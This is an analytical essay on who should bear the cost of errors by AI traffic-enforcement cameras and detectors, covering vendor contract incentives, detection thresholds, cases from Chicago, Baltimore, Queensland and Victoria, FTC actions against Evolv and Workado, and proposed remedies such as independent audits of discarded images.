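The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. But it covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss doesn't by itself create liability, so the directive doesn't cover a wrongful fine.

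A driver who developed clinical depression after a wrongful prosecution might have a claim, and could seek earnings lost through the illness. The driver would still have to show that a product defect caused the illness.

The directive therefore treats the two kinds of error differently. If a defective drowsiness detector misses a driver's fatigue and the car crashes, the people injured may be able to sue the manufacturer under the directive. A driver who loses a licence because the same detector wrongly reported fatigue has to find another basis in national law for a claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

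### Should whoever chooses the threshold pay for its errors?

The case for this rule is that drivers can't adjust a camera. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which here is usually the vendor or the agency. If either has to pay for wrongful fines, it has a reason to raise a threshold that produces too many.

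But it might raise the threshold too far. Let F be the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a driver committed the offence. Flagging the driver has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not flagging has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful fine costs $300 and a miss adds $100 of crash risk, the system should flag only drivers who are more than 75% likely to be guilty. A vendor that pays for false positives but not for misses would pay least by flagging nobody. The contract would therefore have to penalise misses too, and checking a random sample of the images that the AI excluded would give an estimate of how many there were.

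It can also be unclear who chose the threshold. The vendor may supply a default that the agency changes, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. In Queensland, where reviewers stop about 95% of flags before they can harm anyone, it would be fairer to charge the vendor for wrongful fines than for every wrong flag.

The rule would also have missed the large errors in Queensland, New York and England, because none of them came from a detection threshold. They came from a rule for adding points, an incomplete map and a delay between two systems. Whoever controlled the part that failed should therefore be liable, whether or not that part was a threshold.

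Vendors would probably include the expected cost of errors in their prices, so taxpayers would still pay some of it. But a vendor that made fewer errors could charge less. A small vendor might go bankrupt after an error that affected many cases, which is a reason to require insurance.

The agency should pay the driver first, because the driver knows which agency issued the fine and may not know who made the camera. It should refund the fine and add a fixed sum for time and expense, without requiring a separate lawsuit. The agency could then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor controlled the part that failed. If the agency ignored early warnings, it should pay for the errors that followed.

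## How do vendors' incentives affect where detection thresholds are set?

A vendor paid per ticket has a reason to prefer a lower detection threshold than the public would want, unless its contract also makes wrongful tickets expensive for the vendor.

As before, let F be the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a miss and p the probability of an offence. The public's total cost is lowest if the system reports a violation only when

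p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful fine is relative to a miss. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful fine is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

A detector's score usually isn't a probability of guilt, so somebody has to convert one into the other, and the conversion depends on the base rate, b. In terms of the likelihood ratio (LR), the same rule is to report a violation only when

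LR > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

If a wrongful fine counts as ten times as bad as a missed offence, a fine is justified only when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 90 on a road where 10% of drivers are holding a phone, and above 990 where only 1% are. Detections from the invented phone camera have a likelihood ratio of 90, which is right at the minimum for the first road and far below it for the second. A vendor that gives every customer the same detection threshold will therefore set it wrongly for many of them, even if it has no wish to issue more tickets.

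### When does a doubtful ticket pay?

Suppose a vendor receives $30 per ticket and owes a $200 penalty whenever a driver gets a wrongful ticket overturned. Drivers manage this for only 5% of wrongful tickets. The vendor's expected gain from a ticket is then

30 − (1 − p) × 0.05 × 200 = 30 − 10(1 − p)

which never falls below $20. Every ticket pays, including one sent to a driver who is certainly innocent. If the vendor instead owes $300 for every wrongful ticket, whether or not anyone contests it, the expected gain is 30 − 300(1 − p), and only tickets with more than a 90% chance of being correct pay.

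The next table applies both contracts to four invented groups of possible tickets.

| Chance that the driver is guilty | Possible tickets | Gain per ticket, $200 if overturned | Gain per ticket, $300 if wrongful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 9,000 | $29.90 | $27 |
| 92% | 500 | $29.20 | $6 |
| 60% | 500 | $26 | −$90 |
| 20% | 500 | $22 | −$210 |

Under the first contract, the vendor would want to send all four groups. Even if it held back the worst one, 40% of the tickets in the third group would be wrong, but its overall error rate would be only 3.3% because the 9,000 strong cases far outnumber the weak ones. That is well within a limit like Maryland's, which penalises a contractor only when errors exceed 5%. Whether a threshold is too low therefore depends on the error rate among the tickets just above it, rather than on the overall average.

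To make this vendor choose the public's threshold of 91%, the penalty would have to be $330 per wrongful ticket. If only 5% of wrongful tickets are discovered, the penalty for each of those would have to be $6,600. Few contracts set penalties close to that, so a penalty that depends on drivers' complaints is unlikely to be enough by itself.

### How does the type of contract change the calculation?

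| Contract | Value of one more doubtful ticket to the vendor | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per ticket | The fee, less any expected penalty | Too many false positives |
| Share of revenue | Part of the fine, if someone pays it | False positives against people who won't contest |
| Flat fee | Nothing, and reviewing it costs money | Hasty review and too many misses |
| Accuracy guarantee | Depends on how the contract measures accuracy | A good figure that hides one kind of error |

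Under a revenue share, unlike a fee per ticket, the vendor earns nothing from a ticket that a court throws out. But the vendor still profits from ticketing anyone who will pay, guilty or not, and innocent drivers often pay because contesting a ticket costs more than the fine.

A vendor paid a flat fee earns nothing from extra tickets but has a reason to save labour. If its staff review 2.7 million images a year at an assumed cost of 10 cents each, raising the AI's threshold enough to halve that number would save $135,000 a year. The vendor would also miss more offences, and the customer might never notice.

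Some flat fees still depend on how much the cameras collect in fines. Suppose a city owes $5,000 a month for each camera, but a "cost-neutral" clause caps its payment at what the fines bring in. If a camera produces $3,500 in fines, the vendor receives $3,500. Each additional $100 ticket is then worth $100 to the vendor until the payment reaches $5,000, which is a stronger incentive than a fee of $30 per ticket.

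An accuracy guarantee can also reward a worse detector. The hypothetical phone camera correctly classified 98.9% of drivers on the road where 1% were holding a phone. A camera that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99% of them. Under a contract that rewarded overall accuracy, the vendor would therefore earn more by switching the detector off. The guarantee has to cover false positives and misses separately.

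### What have American camera contracts shown?

California bars cities from paying red-light camera vendors per citation or by a percentage of the revenue in contracts made since 2004. But when a flat-fee contract comes up for renewal, a city can still judge the vendor by how much money its cameras raised.

A programme can go badly wrong when the vendor earns money on each ticket, as Baltimore's did. Xerox State & Local Solutions ran the city's speed cameras and received about $19 of each $40 fine. URS, an engineering firm, audited the 2012 tickets for the city and found an error rate above 10%, roughly 40 times what officials had claimed. The city didn't release the audit, but The Baltimore Sun published its findings in January 2014. At about 700,000 tickets a year, a 10% error rate would mean 70,000 wrongful tickets, which would have earned the vendor about $1.3 million if everyone had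 paid.

The audit is strong evidence that drivers received bad tickets, but it reveals little about thresholds. One driver received a speeding ticket even though his car was stopped at a red light. No choice of threshold explains that ticket, because the radar had produced a false speed. A reviewer who watched the video could have caught the error. Pay per ticket may have made the vendor less careful about review, but the error rate alone can't show that, since a flat-fee vendor might have been just as careless. Maryland law already restricted per-ticket pay for contractors that operated speed cameras, but Baltimore maintained that the city, not the vendor, was the operator. The 2014 law that introduced the penalty for excessive errors also closed that loophole.

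Vendors of school-bus cameras, which record drivers who pass a stopped bus, often take a share of the fines. BusPatrol, a large American supplier, typically installs the cameras at no initial cost to the school district. In Suffolk County, New York, its share was 45%, or $112.50 of a $250 fine. This arrangement benefits the district, which risks nothing, because the vendor loses its investment if the cameras catch few offenders. But the vendor also loses money if the programme succeeds and drivers learn to stop. The contract proves that the incentive exists, but not that it affects detections. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the tickets with the weakest evidence from similar counties with different contracts, or from one county before and after it changed its contract.

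### Did Chicago lower its threshold to make money?

The clearest documented change of threshold occurred in Chicago, where Xerox took over the city's red-light cameras from Redflex Traffic Systems in February 2014. The city had told Redflex to reject any violation that followed a yellow light of less than 3.0 seconds, but Xerox accepted yellow lights as short as 2.9 seconds. According to Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014), the change produced 77,000 additional tickets and $7.7 million in fines before the city restored the old limit in September.

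The city's inspector general, Joe Ferguson, found that the city, rather than the vendor, made this decision when it told Xerox to use 2.9 seconds. DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014) reported that Scott Waguespack, an alderman, asked whether this had been "a money decision or a safety decision" and complained that nobody had explained it. Ferguson said he had seen no evidence that the city intended anything "nefarious or unfair".

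Ferguson also pointed out that the lights themselves hadn't changed, and that nearly all of these drivers had still broken the law. A car at 30 mph travels about four and a half feet in a tenth of a second, so the shortfall would rarely have decided whether a driver could stop. Streetsblog Chicago defended the lower limit as closing a loophole for drivers who had run a red light. Some hearing officers nevertheless threw the tickets out. The record proves that the city changed the threshold and that its revenue rose, but not that it made the change to raise revenue.

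The Redflex bribery scandal makes a financial motive easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of how anyone set the cameras. ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* notes that the change came while the city was replacing Redflex amid a corruption investigation. In 2016 a jury convicted John Bills, who had managed the programme for the city, of taking bribes from Redflex. The bribes helped Redflex win and expand its contract.

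A second change in Chicago is harder to interpret. The cameras recorded only cars going faster than a "trigger speed". The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) describes an intersection where the trigger speed fell from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph for about seven weeks in 2011, which led to 1,618 additional citations. At another intersection, a detector was broken for most of four and a half years and may have missed as many as 45,444 violations. At $100 each, the additional citations were worth about $160,000 to the city, while the missed violations may have cost it up to $4.5 million, a loss that an operator trying to maximise revenue would have prevented by repairing the detector.

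That comparison makes incompetence a likelier explanation than greed, but doesn't prove it. The inspector general's staff found no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but said they couldn't rule it out because Redflex maintenance records were missing. The city could identify a likely cause at only three of the twelve intersections where the *Chicago Tribune* had found unexplained jumps in tickets. Without a log of who changed a setting and when, it can be impossible to tell an innocent mistake from a deliberate change.

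### Why would a vendor choose to miss more?

Turnitin sells subscriptions to universities, so it earns nothing from making more accusations and can lose a customer over a false one. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, said in 2023 that the company accepted missing about 15% of AI writing to keep false positives below 1% for documents in which it detected more than 20% AI text. Turnitin later stopped showing exact scores below 20% because it considered them less reliable.

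These are Turnitin's own figures, and they still didn't satisfy every customer. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022, and it disabled the detector in August 2023. If Turnitin's rates applied to whole essays, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 85. It would reach the 91% threshold only if more than about one in ten of a university's essays were AI-written.

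Makers of German speed cameras also have a reason to accept fewer detections, because they need official approval to sell their devices for enforcement. The approval rules let a device automatically cancel a doubtful measurement, for example when a car changed lanes, braked hard or disappeared behind a lorry. The manual may also require the operator to discard doubtful measurements that the device misses. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, regards cancelled measurements as a sign of good quality control. It argues that even if a device cancelled 99% of its measurements, this would mean only that the remaining 1% were not in doubt.

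That goes too far, because the device may not recognise every bad measurement. Suppose it catches 99.5% of them. If 100 of 10,000 measurements are bad, probably at most one of the roughly 9,900 readings that pass will be bad. If 9,900 are bad, about 50 will pass alongside 100 good ones, so a third of the readings that pass will be wrong. Many cancelled measurements would have been accurate, so the danger is smaller than in this example. Still, the Leivtec XV3's errors show that a filter can miss the fault it most needs to catch.

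Discarding doubtful cases is also a choice of threshold, and every cancelled measurement of a speeding car is a miss. German authorities accept those misses because they want courts to trust the remaining readings without examining each one. A DNA laboratory that discards faint peaks makes a similar choice, but the discarded data might have cleared the suspect.

### How many AI flags survive human review?

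Images from Australia's phone and seatbelt cameras go through several thresholds, first the AI's and then the human reviewers'. The Queensland Audit Office's figures for 2024 can be compared with those for July 2023 to September 2025 in the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

| Stage | Queensland | Share of previous stage | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles | Share of previous stage |
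|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI assessment | 208.4 million | | 1,000 | |
| Review by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 147 | 14.7% |
| Review by the state or police | 137,000 | 5.1% | 7 | about 5% |
| Fine | 114,000 | 83% | 6 | about 86% |

The vendor's reviewers in both states rejected about 95% of what the AI selected, though not always because the AI was wrong. In Victoria, they may reject an image because they can't tell whether the driver is holding a phone or a wallet, even if it was a phone. They also reject images from invalid camera sessions, such as those where the camera was in the wrong place.

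The two systems differ much more at the first stage. Victoria's AI flagged 14.7% of vehicles, and Queensland's flagged 1.3% of assessments. Queensland counted some vehicles twice, which explains some of the gap. But even if it counted every vehicle twice, it would have fined about 0.11% of vehicles, compared with 0.6% in Victoria. Victorian drivers may have offended more often, or the police may have placed the cameras on roads where offences are more common. Queensland's AI may also have missed more offences. The published totals can't separate these explanations, because nobody reports how many offences are among the images the AI discarded.

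In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), Greens member Michael Berkman asked for the false-positive and false-negative rates from the system's accuracy tests. The transport minister gave no figure and referred him to the Treasurer. Berkman asked the Treasurer the same question in April, in *Question on Notice No. 323* (2025). More than a year later, *Harnessing AI* reported that there was still no public data on either rate.

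The transport department compares the AI's results with human assessments every week, and its contract with the vendor, Acusensus, includes accuracy targets. The public can't see the results of these checks. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* quotes the department as saying that it can't release the supplier's commercially sensitive information. An error rate would reveal almost nothing about how the software works, so this is a poor reason to withhold one. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* puts the latest extension of the Acusensus contract at A$27.4 million, but doesn't explain how the state calculates the payments.

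The human reviewers have a threshold as well, and accounts of it conflict. The department says that officials issue no fine if glare or reflection prevents them from clearly seeing an offence. *Harnessing AI* says that if a reviewer can't see the belt going over the shoulder, the reviewer treats it as under the arm. Only the first rule gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. Nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, so the difference could affect many drivers. Drivers can't find out which account is right because the reviewers' rules are unpublished.

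Victoria's auditors could examine the process more closely, and concluded that it reduces the risk of wrongful fines. Two of the vendor's employees check each image independently, and a team leader decides if they disagree. The police make the final decision and bear the cost if a driver contests the fine in court. The auditors regarded this as an incentive to be accurate, though it works only to the extent that drivers contest their fines.

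The auditors found weaknesses in how the state supervises the vendor, Jenoptik. The state measures Jenoptik against 21 performance targets, and for some of them it relies on the company's own data without checking it. An outside company tests changes to the AI, which is sensible. But after approving new software in March 2024, the state kept such poor records that it couldn't be certain which version the cameras were using until it approved another version in December 2025. Without knowing which version was running, nobody can determine which error rate applies to a fine from that period.

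Public bodies have a financial interest too. In its business case, Victoria projected A$81 million from fines between April 2023 and June 2025, and the auditors estimated that the programme raised about A$89 million in nearly the same period. They also found that the state couldn't show whether the cameras had reduced deaths or injuries. When officials measure a programme's revenue much better than its safety benefits, they can easily end up with a threshold that suits the budget, even if nobody planned it.

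### Can a regulator stop vendors from exaggerating?

A vendor's incentives also affect what it tells customers. A salesperson may be tempted to promise both more detections and fewer false alarms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such misleading claims.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-based scanners screen people for weapons in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised scanners that would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that means half of everyone screened, a school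 with 1,000 students would face 500 needless searches every morning.

Customers can adjust the sensitivity, as NBC 5 Chicago reported, so a school that chooses a setting also chooses which errors to accept. To make that choice, it needs accurate detection and false-alarm rates. The school also pays for the staff time spent on false alarms. One Utah school district leased its scanners for four years at $70,000 a year and spent another $250,000 a year on security staff to run them. A vendor that doesn't pay those staff has less reason to worry about how many bags they search. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its detection and false-alarm rates.

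The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a detector of AI-written text that the company had advertised as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector had been trained or adapted only for academic writing. A vendor can report a higher accuracy by testing its product on the material it handles best. The final order requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detector works.

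Neither order sets a threshold or a maximum error rate. A vendor may sell a poor detector if it describes the detector truthfully. The orders also depend on the FTC's priorities. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation. That case was about what customers might do with the product, not about false accuracy claims, so it doesn't show that the FTC has lost interest in cases like Workado's.

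### Which remedies would change the threshold?

If the public body set the threshold, a vendor could not lower it to earn more. This rule would not have prevented Chicago's change, because the city ordered it. The inspector general's report warned that unannounced changes to enforcement settings make a programme look unfair. An agency should therefore publish the threshold, its reasons and the date of any change, and keep a log that the vendor can't edit.

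Simple monitoring would catch some unannounced changes. After the failures under Redflex, Chicago introduced a system to flag unusual ticket counts at each camera almost immediately. If the trigger speed fell from 15 to 5 mph, the number of tickets should jump within days. Monitoring for such jumps would miss a threshold that had been wrong from the start.

Published error rates would help drivers and courts as well as buyers, but only if they cover false positives and misses separately, for the threshold and version in use. A vendor shouldn't be the only one to measure them, because it has an interest in the result, and the Victorian audit shows how easily a state can accept a vendor's own data.

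An independent auditor can estimate how many offences the AI misses by checking a random sample of the images it discarded. Queensland's AI discarded about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. If an auditor examined 100,000 of them and found 50 clear offences, that would imply about 103,000 missed offences, nearly as many as the fines issued, with a plausible range of 76,000 to 136,000. At ten seconds per image, the check would take about 280 hours, a small addition to the 2.7 million reviews the vendor's staff already carry out.

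Privacy rules limit such audits but needn't prevent them. In Victoria, the state and its vendor must normally delete an image within 24 hours if the AI rejects it, although they may keep images for up to six months to monitor the system. An auditor would have to draw the sample promptly and finish within those six months. The state broke these rules by keeping some images longer while it checked the AI's accuracy.

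The simplest remedy is to pay the vendor a fee that doesn't depend on detections, and California's ban shows that a legislature can require this. It works best with an audit, because a flat-fee vendor may save money by reviewing less and missing more. The contract could deduct a fixed amount for each wrongful fine and each missed offence that the auditor finds, in a ratio chosen by the public body. If a wrongful fine counts ten times as much as a missed offence, the deductions could be $330 and $33. The auditor would have to scale up the errors in each sample to the whole programme, because otherwise it would count only a tiny fraction of the missed offences. To keep its deductions low, the vendor would then choose a threshold of about 91%, which also minimises the public's costs.
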